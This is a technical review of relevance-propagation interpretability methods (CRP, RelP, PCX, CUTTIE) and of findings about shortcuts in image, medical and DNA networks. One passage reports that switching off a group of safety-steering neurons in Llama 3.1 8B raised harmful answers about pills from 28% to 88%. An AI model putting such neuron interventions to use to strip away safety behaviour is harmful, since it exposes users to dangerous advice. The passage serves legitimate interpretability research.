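Dreyer and colleagues used the sparse autoencoder features they had trained on CLIP to look for cases where a picture matches a text for the wrong reason. Their relevance score, activation times gradient, improves on a common shortcut called the logit lens, which compares a feature's direction with the text as if no other feature were active. Apart from a factor for the feature's strength, the new score is approximately

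L_j − y · cos(v_j, x)

where L_j is the logit lens score, y is the match between picture and text, and the cosine measures how closely the feature's direction v_j aligns with the picture's vector x. The second term appears because CLIP normalises the vector. If the picture already matches the text well, strengthening a feature that points the same way as the picture adds little.

For each ImageNet class, the researchers recorded the mean μ_j and standard deviation σ_j of every feature's relevance in real pictures of that class. They then took pictures of other things that CLIP nevertheless matched strongly with the class name, and computed

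z = (R_j − μ_j) / σ_j

A value above 3 meant that CLIP relied on a feature far more than usual, and a person then inspected that feature. PCX similarly compares a prediction with the typical strategies for its class, but this method looks at one feature at a time.

The search found more than 220 failure cases. Some came from words with two meanings, such as "crane" (a bird or a machine). Others came from compound names such as "Egyptian cat", from words printed in the picture, or from things that often accompany the object. Larger versions of CLIP made fewer of these mistakes. Adding a phrase such as "an image of" to the text reduced the errors caused by printed words but helped less with double meanings.

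Dreyer and colleagues also compared matching images against text with training ordinary classifiers on CLIP's image vectors. The classifiers were much less affected by ambiguous names and printed words, but they relied more on accompanying objects. The researchers reduced the skin-lesion classifier's reliance on red as evidence against melanoma by adding random amounts of the red feature's direction to the vectors during training. Adding red to the test images then lowered accuracy on melanomas by 5.1 percentage points, compared with 20.6 before.

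Only a normalization layer and a linear step separate these features from the match score, so the results support scoring concepts in a transformer but don't test any rule for attention. Finding where in a picture a feature came from requires a pass through the attention layers, like the one Han and colleagues used.

### Relevance patching

Researchers who study language models often test a component's effect by activation patching. They run the model on two similar prompts, copy the component's activation from the second run into the first, and measure how the output changes. This measures the effect directly but takes a separate run for every component. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once by multiplying each change in activation by the gradient, although gradients can be unreliable in deep networks.

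Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, replace the gradient with a coefficient from LRP. If a component has activation a and relevance R, the coefficient is ρ = R / a, and relevance patching (RelP) estimates the effect as

(a_patch − a) · ρ

In the small network from earlier, hidden unit A has an activation of 3 and a relevance of 6, so its coefficient is 6 / 3 = 2. Replacing the 3 with a 1 should change the output by (1 − 3) × 2 = −4, and it does, from 4 to 0. Replacing the 3 with a 0 gives a predicted change of −6, which is A's relevance with the sign reversed. RelP can therefore measure relevance against any reference activation, while CRP implicitly compares with zero.

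The researchers tested RelP on 100 pairs of prompts in which one person gives an object to another and the model has to name the recipient. The second prompt in each pair swaps the two names. For the feed-forward outputs of GPT-2 Large, attribution patching's estimates had a correlation of 0.006 with the effects measured by activation patching, while RelP's had a correlation of 0.956. RelP did better than attribution patching on all eight models tested, but the gains were smaller for attention outputs. Like the 2022 method, RelP treats attention weights as constants, so it leaves out AttnLRP's softmax rule.

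RelP can also find circuits, the small sets of components that produce a behaviour. To test a circuit, researchers replace everything outside it with average activations and measure how much of the original performance survives:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m is a measure of performance, C is the circuit, M is the whole model, and ∅ is the model with every component averaged. RelP produced circuits for subject-verb agreement that were about as faithful as those from integrated gradients, which needed ten steps per estimate. In the tiny model Pythia-70M, about 100 sparse autoencoder features accounted for most of the performance, while about 1,500 neurons accounted for only half.

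That seemed to count against neurons as concepts, but the result depends on which values researchers call neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that earlier comparisons used the outputs of the feed-forward networks. When they used the activations before the second linear step instead, the circuits were about 100 times smaller. With RelP, roughly 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B gave almost perfect faithfulness on verb agreement, matching the sparse autoencoders.

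### From neurons to attribution graphs

The same researchers traced how Llama answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. RelP selected 257 neurons, and the researchers picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups, including "Dallas", "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activity of five of the groups changed the model's top answer, but changing the "state" group did not. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for instance, made the model name the capital of another state.

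Such a diagram is an attribution graph, which extends a composition graph to a whole model. Many researchers build these graphs from transcoders, small networks trained to imitate a feed-forward layer using features that are rarely active. Substituting them for the original layers produces a replacement model. RelP's replacement model instead simplifies the operations only for the backward pass and leaves the prediction unchanged.

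| | Transcoder graph | Neuron graph with RelP |
|---|---|---|
| What receives a score | Learned features | The model's own neurons |
| Extra training | Transcoders for each model | None |
| Reconstruction error | Separate error terms with no interpretation | None |
| Formation of attention weights | Usually unexplained | Unexplained |
| Main difficulty for a reader | Features may split or absorb concepts | Many neurons, some polysemantic |

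When Rezaei Jafari and colleagues removed the autoencoder error terms in the residual stream from their circuits, performance collapsed. A neuron graph avoids this problem, but it still drops neurons below a chosen threshold, and a person has to interpret the hundreds that remain.

ADAG, the system that describes neurons by their inputs and effects, automates much of this work. It groups neurons only if they respond to similar tokens and affect the output in similar ways. Arora and colleagues applied it to a prompt that sometimes got Llama 3.1 8B to give dangerous advice about pills. Normally, 28% of the answers were harmful. Switching off a group of 13 neurons that responded to "pills" and steered the model toward safe answers raised this to 88%. It also raised the share of incoherent answers from 5% to 21%, so it affected more than the safety of the answers. Doubling the activity of a group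 that responded to the word "ridiculous" in the prompt raised the share of harmful answers to 90%.

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, built graphs with AttnLRP to explain mistakes on ordinary benchmarks. They propagated relevance back from the difference between the logits of the wrong token and a correct alternative, so evidence that supported both tokens equally cancelled out. The method could handle agent tasks averaging more than 12,000 tokens, but they found a suitable pair of tokens for only 17% to 41% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, and only some of the resulting explanations were informative. Each node was a token's whole vector in one layer, so the graphs showed where information flowed but didn't separate the concepts within it.

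### Newer architectures and larger models

In mixture-of-experts models, a whole expert could also serve as the unit. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) labels the experts of OLMoE-1B-7B and tests the labels on new sentences. For example, in "We need to address the elephant in the room", the second "the" should activate a particular expert, which should then raise the score of "room". The study ranks experts by direct logit attribution, which measures an expert's direct contribution to the output but not its effects through later layers. LRP would include those effects, and AttnLRP already has a rule for the router.

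State-space models replace attention with a running summary of the text, which they update at each token. Rezaei Jafari and other researchers adapted LRP to one such model, Mamba, in 2024, and RelP borrows two of its rules from that work. RelP has so far been tested only on transformers, so its results don't show how well relevance identifies individual concepts in a state-space model.

People have usually had to write rules for the modules of each new architecture. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) attaches rules to the basic operations that PyTorch records during a prediction, such as addition and multiplication. This could avoid the rewriting that Zennit requires, but the choice of rules still affects the scores.

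Other recent work uses relevance scores without interpreting concepts. *Attribution-Guided Continual Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) extends AttnLRP's rules to a model's weights and uses the resulting scores to guide further training. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) uses the relevance of input tokens to reduce false statements as a model generates its answer.

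The largest model with published relevance scores for individual neurons appears to be Qwen3 32B, on which Arora and colleagues repeated some of their ADAG analyses. Mixtral 8x7B has more weights in total, but the AttnLRP tests on it covered only input tokens. Most of the evidence that changing relevant neurons has the expected effect comes from models with about 8 billion weights or fewer. The comparison between RelP and activation patching used models with up to 7 billion weights.

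## Shortcuts and other findings in trained networks

Researchers have used CRP mainly to look for shortcuts. Heatmaps and example images can suggest that a network relies on a shortcut, but confirming this requires an intervention, such as deleting the channels involved or adding the feature to other images. Some published findings have passed such a test, while others rest only on what people saw in the images.

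### The watermark on the safe

Achtibat and colleagues wanted to know whether VGG-16 had responded to the watermark on a photograph of a safe or to the door behind it, so they ranked the channels in one layer by their region scores within the highlighted band. Channel 361, the detector of thin white lines that the network uses mainly for lettering, was among the highest ranked. Judging by their RelMax images, the other top channels were also used for lettering.

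The researchers then set the 20 most relevant channels in the band to zero, one after another, and recorded the network's confidence in its four leading classes. The watermark channels helped the network recognise the safe, but the classification didn't depend on them, so the network must also have used other features, at least in this photograph.

Ranking the classes by the relevance of channel 361 revealed similar watermarks in photographs of whistles, mops, screws, mosquito nets and can openers. The conditional heatmaps for these classes placed the channel's relevance on the watermarks' letters. The watermarks are so faint that people checking the dataset could easily have missed them.

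"Puma" and "spider web" also ranked high, but for those classes the relevance fell on the puma's whiskers and the threads of the web, which are legitimate evidence. Deleting the channel would remove both the shortcut for safes and some of the evidence for pumas. Achtibat and colleagues therefore suggest correcting the network separately for each class. They inferred from the heatmaps that deleting the channel would make the network worse at recognizing pumas, but did not measure this.

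In the photograph labelled "swimming trunks", the leading channels responded to skin, hair and water. When the researchers deleted the channels most relevant to the man's skin, the network's confidence, by contrast, fell quickly, which confirms that the prediction depended on those channels. Judging whether they encode a shortcut still depends on the names people gave them, since deleting legitimate evidence would also lower the confidence.

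Achtibat and colleagues did not run such a test on their classifier of male and female faces. In a photograph of a woman in yellow clothing, the heatmap showed evidence against "female" around her collar. Two of the five leading channels responded to shirt collars in general, which suggests that the collar itself mattered, not just its colour. The network also classified one of the male authors as female when he wore a blonde hairpiece. Both cases suggest that it had learned stereotypes about clothing and hair, but neither measures how often these stereotypes change a prediction.

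### Plasters in a skin-lesion classifier

Many photographs in the ISIC 2019 collection of skin lesions show colourful sticking plasters, mostly next to harmless lesions. Achtibat and colleagues trained a VGG-16 network on this collection and used CRP to find channels that respond to plasters. In one photograph, the most relevant channel of a high layer was channel 248, which they named "colorful band-aid". The most relevant channel of the first layer responded to yellow. Both channels were active on the plaster, and their relevance was concentrated there.

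The researchers tested this by adding plasters inside the network. They took the activations at the positions of a plaster in one image and blended them into the same positions in another image:

Z_m(α) = Z_m + α M (Z_p − Z_m)

Here Z_m holds the activations for the image without a plaster, Z_p holds those for the image with one, and M is 1 at the plaster's positions and 0 elsewhere. Raising α from 0 to 1 gradually replaces the original activations. In 160 randomly chosen images, this raised the score for harmless moles the most and lowered the score for melanoma the most. In some images it changed the predicted class. Channel 248 and two other plaster channels gained relevance.

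The reverse experiment used 25 images that contained plasters. The researchers replaced the activations at the plaster's positions with average activations from a picture of bare skin. The score for harmless moles fell, and channel 248 lost relevance.

The two experiments are good evidence that the network treats plasters as a sign of a harmless lesion. They are weaker evidence about channel 248 itself, because the researchers replaced the activations of every channel at those positions. Inserting a plaster also overwrites whatever was there, so part of the fall in the melanoma score could come from covering the lesion.

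### From finding a shortcut to correcting it

*Reveal to Revise* turns such findings into a four-step repair procedure: find the shortcut, describe and locate it, correct the network, and test the network again. The first step uses CRP alongside spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which clusters the explanations of many predictions to find unusual groups.

CRP and SpRAy don't always find the same problems. In a network that estimates children's ages from X-rays of their hands, CRP revealed a channel for the letter "L", but SpRAy produced no cluster for it. The letter is a lead marker that radiologists place beside the hand to show that it is the left one. The dataset's creators had scaled all hands to a similar size, so the marker looks larger next to a small child's hand, and the network could estimate age from the size of the letter.

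Once they have found a shortcut, the researchers collect images that contain it and train a concept activation vector, from which LRP locates the shortcut in each image. The corrections then work in different ways:

- **Right for the Right Reasons (RRR)** retrains the network with a penalty for sensitivity to the pixels of the shortcut.
- **Contextual decomposition explanation penalization (CDEP)** also adds a penalty, but measures the importance of those pixels from the forward pass.
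- **Augmentive ClArC** adds the shortcut's direction to the activations of all training images, so that it no longer helps to predict the class.
- **Projective ClArC** needs no retraining. It shifts each image's activations along the direction until they match the average for clean images.

The version of RRR in the study uses the penalty

|∇f| · M / (‖∇f‖ ‖M‖)

where ∇f is the gradient of the predicted class's score and M marks the shortcut's pixels. If an image had two pixels with gradients of 3 and 4 and the shortcut covered the first, the penalty would be 3/5 = 0.6. It would drop to zero if the score no longer depended on that pixel.

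In an example of Projective ClArC, the activations are (3, 4) and the direction is (0.6, 0.8), so the component along the direction is 5. If clean images average 2 along it, the method subtracts three times the direction and leaves (1.2, 1.6). This lowers the first channel from 3 to 1.2, which would also weaken a valid concept that uses that channel.

The researchers retrained only the last fully connected layers, for 10 passes through the training data. They tested each network on the original images and on images with the shortcut added. Besides plasters, they planted a shortcut of their own by writing the words "Clever Hans" on 10% of the melanoma training images. The table shows the results without and with RRR, which gave the most consistent improvements:

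| Shortcut and network | Share of relevance on the shortcut | Accuracy with the shortcut added | Accuracy on original images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaster, VGG-16 | 45.5% → 14.3% | 71.5% → 74.4% | 80.1% → 78.0% |
| Plaster, ResNet-18 | 33.1% → 30.3% | 76.8% → 77.1% | 83.3% → 83.4% |
| Plaster, EfficientNet-B0 | 45.6% → 34.5% | 80.1% → 80.1% | 85.4% → 84.6% |
| Text, VGG-16 | 76.3% → 12.0% | 19.1% → 32.4% | 86.9% → 85.4% |
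| Text, ResNet-18 | 37.6% → 16.9% | 35.6% → 75.7% | 89.5% → 84.8% |
| Text, EfficientNet-B0 | 63.9% → 24.6% | 30.2% → 65.9% | 90.8% → 89.8% |

Reducing the influence of plasters raised accuracy by at most 3 percentage points. Some of the remaining gap may come from pasted plasters hiding part of the lesion rather than from the shortcut. The planted text lowered accuracy far more, and reducing its influence brought larger gains in all three networks.

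Relevance was a poor guide to how well a correction had worked, so a corrected network's predictions need testing as well as its heatmaps. In VGG-16, the share of relevance on the text fell from 76% to 12%, but adding the text still misled the network on about two thirds of the images. In EfficientNet-B0, augmentive ClArC raised accuracy from 30.2% to 79.4%, while the share of relevance on the text rose slightly, from 63.9% to 65.6%. The researchers suggest that this method encourages the network to develop other strategies without penalising its use of the text.

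RRR raised VGG-16's accuracy on X-rays with an added "L" marker from 62.2% to 65.7% and left its accuracy on the original images almost unchanged. Augmentive ClArC raised ResNet-18's accuracy on the marked X-rays by more, from 66.6% to 74.4%.

The procedure can also remove several shortcuts in turn. The researchers corrected VGG-16 first for ink marks that doctors draw on the skin, then for plasters and finally for rulers, keeping the earlier penalties in place. Accuracy on images with each shortcut added rose by 0.6, 3.0 and 3.1 points respectively, while accuracy on the original images fell by 0.2 points. Correcting for the ink marks alone had already reduced the relevance on plasters from 45.5% to 35.0%, perhaps because the network used overlapping features for both.

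### Later versions of the procedure

In a 2025 follow-up, Pahde and colleagues extended the procedure to images of the digestive tract, chest X-rays and heart signals, and to vision transformers. They also reduced the labelling work. The software fits a direction using a few images with a known shortcut, then ranks the other images by how strongly their activations point in that direction. A person checks the top of the list and corrects the labels, and the software fits the direction again. The team found images with rulers or pacemakers that earlier annotators had missed. Directions were generally better than the best single neuron at finding such images.

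Searching for unusual channels or images can miss a shortcut that dominates the network's behaviour. For example, the researchers added a brightness change to chest X-rays. This change was hard to see in a map of the channels but easy to find with PCX, which groups a class's predictions by the concepts they use.

The follow-up also measured the damage that a correction can do to valid concepts. Projective ClArC normally changes every image. A newer "reactive" version changes only the images that appear to contain the shortcut. The table shows the accuracy of ResNet-50 after each correction:

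| Planted shortcut | Projective, clean images | Reactive, clean images | Reactive, shortcut added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microscope circle on skin images | 82% | 87% | 60% |
| Timestamp on digestive-tract images | 83% | 97% | 92% |
| Brightness of chest X-rays | 72% | 81% | 76% |

The reactive version avoided much of the damage on clean images. It still left a 27-point gap for the microscope circle, so the network still partly depended on that shortcut. All the methods compared improved accuracy when the shortcut was present, but each needs a good description of the shortcut, and a person must decide which concepts the network should stop using.

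The circle was also difficult to locate. The networks responded only to its border, so the software marked only the border, but the researchers had counted the whole dark area as the shortcut.

### Evidence from the background

A segmentation network assigns a class to every pixel, and an object detector draws labeled boxes around objects. Ordinary heatmaps for these networks often look much like the mask or box already produced, so they add little. *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations* presents L-CRP, a version of CRP that shows which concepts produced the mask or box and whether they come from the object or its surroundings.

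Only the starting point of the backward pass changes. For a segmentation network, the software gives the chosen class a relevance of 1 at every pixel the network assigned to that class, and 0 everywhere else. The user can also start from part of the mask, such as the wheels of a bus. For a detector, relevance starts from the class score of a single bounding box, so two objects of the same class get separate explanations.

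The researchers then calculate a context score for each concept, which is the average share of its positive relevance that lies outside the object. If a conditional heatmap has positive relevance of 6 inside the box and 2 outside, the score for that image is 2/8 = 0.25. Boxes usually include some background in their corners, so the score can underestimate the influence of the surroundings.

The score must be calculated separately for each class. One channel in the detector YOLOv6 responds to a wavy texture. This texture is part of the object when the network detects a bird with feathers or a bed with a blanket, but part of the background when it detects a boat on water. Activation maps also exaggerate the role of the background. A channel for giraffe skin is active on every giraffe in a picture, so most of its activation lies outside any one animal's box.

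To check the scores, the researchers altered the backgrounds with noise or plain colours and measured how much each concept's relevance changed. Across four networks, this change correlated with the context score at 0.55 to 0.80. Scores based on activation correlated with it at 0.50 to 0.71, but their typical error was more than twice as large (0.40 against 0.17). This check still relies on relevance, so it doesn't show how much the background affects the detection itself.

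Two further experiments did measure that effect. YOLOv6 appeared to use dogs as evidence for frisbees. When the researchers edited a dog out of one photograph, the network no longer detected the frisbee. Deleting the dog channels lowered the frisbee score by only about 6% on average in pictures with a dog, and had little effect in pictures without one.

Deleting channels for people lowered the score for surfboards more than deleting surfboard channels lowered the score for people. This is probably because 97% of the training pictures with a surfboard also contain a person, but only 5% of those with a person contain a surfboard. In some pictures, deleting just three background channels made the network miss the surfboard.

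### Floods and cars seen from drones

Heydari, Said and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-based explanations of Segmentation and Detection models in Natural Disaster Management*, used CRP and PCX to explain two networks applied to drone pictures of flooding in Germany's Ahr valley. PIDNet outlined the water, and a YOLO detector detected cars. PIDNet multiplies some signals by gate values between 0 and 1, which required a new propagation rule. The rule assigns all the relevance to the signal and none to the gate, so it cannot show which concepts opened or closed a gate.

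A test of the channel scores involved deleting and restoring channels for 100 predictions. Ranking channels by relevance worked much better than ranking them by activation, which was only slightly better than random. Simple gradients also did well, so the result is stronger evidence against relying on activation alone than for LRP in particular.

PCX divided the car detections into four groups: white cars, dark cars, red ambulances and blurred cars. The blurred group made up 11% of the training examples, and its pattern of relevance was almost the opposite of the average for cars. Heydari and colleagues suggest that an operator could treat detections in this group as less reliable. For floods, they used ten groups, including long, narrow stretches of water, wide flooded areas and flooded streets.

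In one picture, the detector mistook a roof window for a white car. PCX flagged the prediction as unusual because a concept for the side windows of white vehicles was far more relevant than it was in the closest group of real detections. The example images make the error easy to understand. But this is a single case, and PCX can also flag correct predictions. To use it as a warning system, one would need to know how many errors it catches and how many false alarms it raises.

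### Heart signals

Researchers can apply CRP to any data that people can usefully display, including electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. Achtibat and colleagues trained a small convolutional network to sort single heartbeats from 47 people into five categories. At least two cardiologists had labelled each beat. For one abnormal beat that started in the heart's lower chambers, the heatmap marked a steep fall in the signal and the slight rebound after it. On average, channel 41 was the most relevant channel in its layer for this kind of beat.

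They describe the channel as a detector for a high peak followed by a valley, which matches the textbook description of such beats and suggests the network learned something medically sensible. However, their diagram labels the same channel "low, rising signal", which shows how uncertain a name based on example curves can be. The channel carried only 4.4% of the total absolute relevance, and they did not test whether altering the signal or deleting the channel would change the prediction.

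Pahde and colleagues tested relevance-based methods on heart signals by planting a shortcut for diagnosing a thickened heart muscle. They added constant noise to the first second of one ECG lead in some recordings of patients with the condition. Relevance-based searches of both the recordings and the channels revealed the noise. But it did not always stand out as an unusual concept, and in those cases PCX gave a clearer view. The experiment shows that these methods can find a planted fault in ECG data, but it did not test whether they can discover a new sign of disease.

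### Brain scans in Alzheimer's disease

Tinauer, Damulina and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable concept mappings of MRI*, trained a network to distinguish people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy controls. They used maps of R2*, a magnetic property that rises with the amount of iron in the brain's grey matter, instead of ordinary brain scans. The data included 226 scans from 117 patients and 226 from 219 controls of similar age and sex. Over 30 training runs, the network's balanced accuracy averaged about 76%, with 70% of the patients' scans and 82% of the controls' classified correctly.

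The researchers applied CRP to the eight channels of the last convolutional layer in the best run. The most relevant areas were in and around the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain where earlier studies had found extra iron in Alzheimer's patients. The training procedure rewarded the network for placing relevance inside the brain, so the absence of relevance outside it is not a finding. But it did not reward relevance in the basal ganglia more than elsewhere in the brain.

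Tinauer and colleagues also compared the R2* values without the network. The median in the left basal ganglia was 30.8 per second for patients and 29.0 for controls, and the difference on the right side was similar. This confirms that the region contained information that could separate the two groups.

The R2* comparison did not fully match the CRP results. For the most important channel, relevance differed between the groups in the left basal ganglia but not in the right, although R2* differed on both sides. Relevance also differed in the left pallidum, which is part of this region, but R2* there did not differ significantly. These mismatches can occur because a network can use the shape or arrangement of a structure as well as its average R2* value. The claim that the network relied on iron is based on the maps and their agreement with earlier research, as the researchers did not delete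 channels or alter the R2* values in the scans.

### Testing which units carry information about DNA

*Localizing Predictive Concepts Encoded in Neural Representations via Hierarchical Testing*, an October 2026 study of DNA accessibility in zebrafish, adds statistical tests to CRP. People can't recognise a meaningful DNA pattern at a glance, so the researchers wanted to know which of the network's 352 channels to study further. A high relevance score isn't enough, because a network can rely heavily on a channel that has no real connection to accessibility.

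The CUTTIE procedure tests whether a channel's relevance helps to predict the accessibility measured in the laboratory, beyond what the relevance of the layer's other channels can predict. It uses the other channels to predict both the measurements and the relevance of the channel being tested, then checks whether the errors in the two predictions are correlated.

Similar channels can hide one another in such a test, since each adds little once the other is known. CUTTIE therefore arranges the channels of a layer in a tree of clusters and starts with the whole layer. It moves on to smaller clusters only when the larger one passes. A cluster C passes if

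p_C × M / |C| ≤ α

where p_C is the cluster's p-value, M is the number of channels in the layer, |C| is the number in the cluster and α is the accepted risk of making even one false selection in the layer. With 32 channels and α = 0.05, the whole layer needs a p-value of at most 0.05, a cluster of eight needs 0.0125, and a single channel needs about 0.0016.

The researchers first tried this on artificial DNA, where they knew the right answer. They built a layer of 32 channels, eight of which were informative and used by the network. Another eight were shortcuts, which the network used although their patterns had no effect on the outcome. The shortcuts were just as relevant as the right channels, and their heatmaps showed equally clear patterns. As a result of their equal relevance, picking the eight most relevant channels found only about half of the right ones and included a wrong one in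 almost every run. CUTTIE kept the risk of a false selection close to the intended 5%, and with at least 2,000 sequences it found nearly all the right channels.

In the zebrafish network, CUTTIE selected 112 of the 352 channels, with at most a 2.5% chance of making any false selection. The researchers then used conditional heatmaps to extract the DNA pattern that each selected channel responds to and compared it with a database of patterns that known regulatory proteins bind to. Several first-layer channels matched proteins that biologists already associate with the corresponding cell types, such as GATA2 in the endoderm, the tissue that forms the gut. The network was trained without any information about these patterns, so the matches are an independent check on what the channels detect.

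The guarantee covers only the selection of channels. The researchers call the heatmaps and database matches descriptive, and a selected pattern need not itself cause the difference in accessibility. In one version of the artificial test, CUTTIE selected some shortcuts because their patterns often appeared together with informative ones that the network ignored. CUTTIE could likewise select a pattern in real DNA because it often appears with another pattern, or with some other property of the same region of the genome.

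## Tests of the scores and of human readers

A channel's relevance score should reflect how much the prediction depended on that channel. Researchers usually test this by switching channels off and measuring the change in the output. Testing whether people draw the right conclusions from the scores and pictures requires studies with human participants.

### Switching channels off in order of relevance

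In channel flipping, researchers set the channels of a layer to zero one after another, usually starting with the most relevant. Achtibat and colleagues ran this test on 250 random ImageNet photographs that VGG-16 classified with a probability above 50%. After each deletion, they recorded the network's confidence as a share of its original value. The table gives the average results for the last convolutional layer, which has 512 channels:

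| Share | Channels that together hold this share of the relevance | Deletions that lower confidence by this share |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 58 | 14 |
| 90% | 74 | 16 |
| 95% | 100 | 20 |

About 300 of the 512 channels played no part in an average prediction.

The two columns differ partly because relevance divides up a class's score, while a class's probability depends on its lead over other classes. Suppose a network has only two classes, and their scores of 10 and 6 give the first a probability of 98%. If deleting some channels removes 60% of the first score and leaves the second unchanged, the scores become 4 and 6, and the first class's probability falls by 88%, to 12%. It therefore takes fewer channels to overturn a prediction than to account for its whole score. Even so, 14 channels are more than the five a typical concept atlas displays.

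The researchers also deleted channels in the opposite order, starting with those that count against the class. Removing those channels usually raises confidence. Confidence fell below 15% of its original value only after they had removed 508 of the 512 channels. Because the early deletions tend to raise confidence, this result shows that a few channels were enough to support the prediction, but not that the others had no effect.

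Removing the most relevant channels first lowered confidence more slowly in earlier layers than in later ones, and removing the least relevant first lowered it sooner. Achtibat and colleagues attribute this to the simpler features in these layers, such as edges, which many classes share and which can partly replace one another.

Skip connections in a ResNet-34 let relevance bypass entire layers, so its layers can be compared by how much relevance they receive. One layer received about 52% of the relevance on average, and deleting its channels strongly reduced the network's confidence. Another received about 0.6%, and the network kept more than 80% of its confidence when all of that layer's channels were set to zero. Relevance can therefore help users decide which layers to examine, although these two layers were extreme cases.

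### Relevance compared with simpler scores

None of these tests included a competing way to rank the channels. Dreyer and colleagues made such a comparison when they chose a score for PCX. They used 20 ImageNet classes and averaged the results over several layers.

To measure faithfulness, they deleted channels in the order given by the closest prototype and recorded how far the class score fell. Sparseness measures how strongly a score concentrates on a few channels. Coverage is again the share of predictions matched to the correct strategy. Higher is better in every column:

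| Channel score | Faithfulness, VGG-16 | Faithfulness, ResNet-18 | Faithfulness, EfficientNet-B0 | Sparseness, VGG-16 | Coverage, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, ε rule throughout | 12.2 | 14.2 | 7.4 | 37.1 | 56.4% |
| LRP, mixed rules | 12.6 | 13.6 | 7.5 | 21.0 | 42.3% |
| Input times gradient | 12.2 | 14.2 | 6.7 | 37.1 | 56.2% |
| Guided backpropagation | 12.0 | 13.0 | 6.0 | 31.1 | 43.6% |
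| Largest activation | 11.9 | 12.5 | 6.3 | 7.1 | 27.5% |
| Average activation | 11.1 | 13.1 | 5.9 | 11.4 | 24.8% |

Guided backpropagation is a version of the gradient that discards negative values at every ReLU.

The differences in faithfulness are small. On VGG-16, ranking channels by their largest activation scored 11.9, 6% below the best method. One possible reason is that the deletions followed a prototype, which averages many predictions, instead of the scores for the image itself. Relevance had a much larger advantage in coverage, where it was about twice as good as activation at telling similar animals apart.

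Dreyer and colleagues also measured stability, or how little the prototypes changed when they came from different parts of the data. On VGG-16, stability was 99.3% for the largest activation and 91.7% for the ε rule. But a score that is nearly the same for every channel will also be stable, and the low sparseness of activation suggests that its scores were nearly uniform.

The deletion test by Heydari and colleagues on networks for floods and cars showed a clearer difference between relevance and activation. The ε rule, gradients and Grad-CAM, which weights each channel's activation by its average gradient, gave the best rankings. The researchers tested only the last four convolutional layers of the flood network, because the earlier ones run in three parallel branches and it is unclear how to compare channels across branches.

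The ε rule ranked channels better than the other LRP rules. But Heydari and colleagues note that the z+ rule does better in localization tests, which check whether relevance falls on the labelled object. These tests give a correct explanation a low score if the network relies on the background.

Achtibat and colleagues' mixture of rules is a compromise between these results. In VGG-16, every weighted layer above the last convolutional layer uses the ε rule, so this rule alone determines the scores of that convolutional layer's channels. The z+ rule then shapes the channels' heatmaps.

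### What setting a channel to zero can prove

If deleting a channel changes the output, the network's computation depended on it. But if the output stays the same, the channel may still have contributed. Suppose two channels a and b feed an output that cannot exceed 1:

y = min(a + b, 1)

If both channels equal 1, deleting either one leaves the output at 1, but deleting both lowers it to 0. The basic LRP rule gives both channels a relevance of zero, because a small change in either has no effect on the output. Deleting one channel at a time would therefore appear to confirm these scores, even though the two channels together determine the output.

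Deleting many channels in sequence can reveal such pairs, but it assigns the whole drop to whichever channel is deleted second. It can also miss a pair if other features support the same prediction. This may be why VGG-16 still recognised the safe after losing 20 watermark channels.

Deletion can also put the network in a state that never occurred during training. A ReLU channel is normally zero when its pattern is absent, but zero is less usual for a channel that is active in almost every image, or for the 20 most relevant channels of a layer all at once. The output may then collapse because the network was not trained on such a combination of activations, rather than because it lacks the evidence those channels carried. Replacing each activation with its average over many images is often less disruptive, but the test then measures how the image differs from a typical one instead. Retraining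 the network without the deleted channels would avoid the unfamiliar state, but the retrained network might use the remaining channels differently.

Setting activations to zero also favours some scores over others. Activation times gradient estimates how much the output would fall if the activation dropped to zero, so it has an advantage in this test. A test with another replacement value could rank the methods differently.

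Channel flipping doesn't test conditional heatmaps, because it deletes a channel at every position. To test a heatmap, researchers would have to alter the pixels it marks and check whether the channel's contribution changes more than other channels' contributions do. Flipping also doesn't test whether the name someone has given the channel is accurate.

### Why different channels can get similar heatmaps

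Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) proved in *When Explanations Lie* that, under the z+ rule, relevance gradually loses information about where it started as it passes through many layers. This is an objection to the heatmaps more than to the scores.

For a given image, the z+ rule computes a layer's relevance by multiplying the relevance of the layer above by a matrix. Each column contains the shares of relevance that one upper unit sends to the lower units. These shares are never negative and add up to 1, so a unit's map is a weighted average of the maps of the units below it. Each additional layer averages the maps again, which makes them more alike.

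A small example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose every layer has two units. The first sends 70% of its relevance to the first unit below and 30% to the second, while the second sends 40% and 60%. The table shows where one unit of relevance ends up:

| Layers passed | Starting at the first unit | Starting at the second unit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 and 0.30 | 0.40 and 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.61 and 0.39 | 0.52 and 0.48 |
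| 3 | 0.583 and 0.417 | 0.556 and 0.444 |

Each layer reduces the difference to 30% of its previous size. With enough layers, both maps approach 0.571 and 0.429. In general, if C is the product of all the matrices, its columns approach a single list of values c. Any starting relevance v then gives almost the same map:

C v ≈ (Σ_i v_i) c

Only the total relevance affects the result, so every channel would get the same picture at a different strength.

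Sixt and colleagues measured this in trained networks by sending five random patterns of relevance down from the same layer for each of 200 ImageNet images. Under the z+ rule, the resulting maps had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99, where 1 means identical apart from overall strength. The VGG-16 heatmaps explaining one photograph as a Persian cat and as a King Charles spaniel were almost indistinguishable.

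CRP normally uses the ε rule near the output, which reduces the problem. Sixt and colleagues tested a similar mixture, using the basic rule in the fully connected layers and either the z+ rule or a related one in the convolutional layers. On VGG-16, the heatmaps changed when the upper layers changed, but mainly in how strong whole areas were, while the fine details stayed the same. Convolutional filters pass relevance only to nearby positions, so the maps become alike within each area rather than across the whole image.

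The mixture didn't solve the problem on ResNet-50. This network averages over all positions before its only fully connected layer. Its last convolutional layers have just 7 × 7 positions, so relevance that passes through a few 3 × 3 filters spreads over most of the image.

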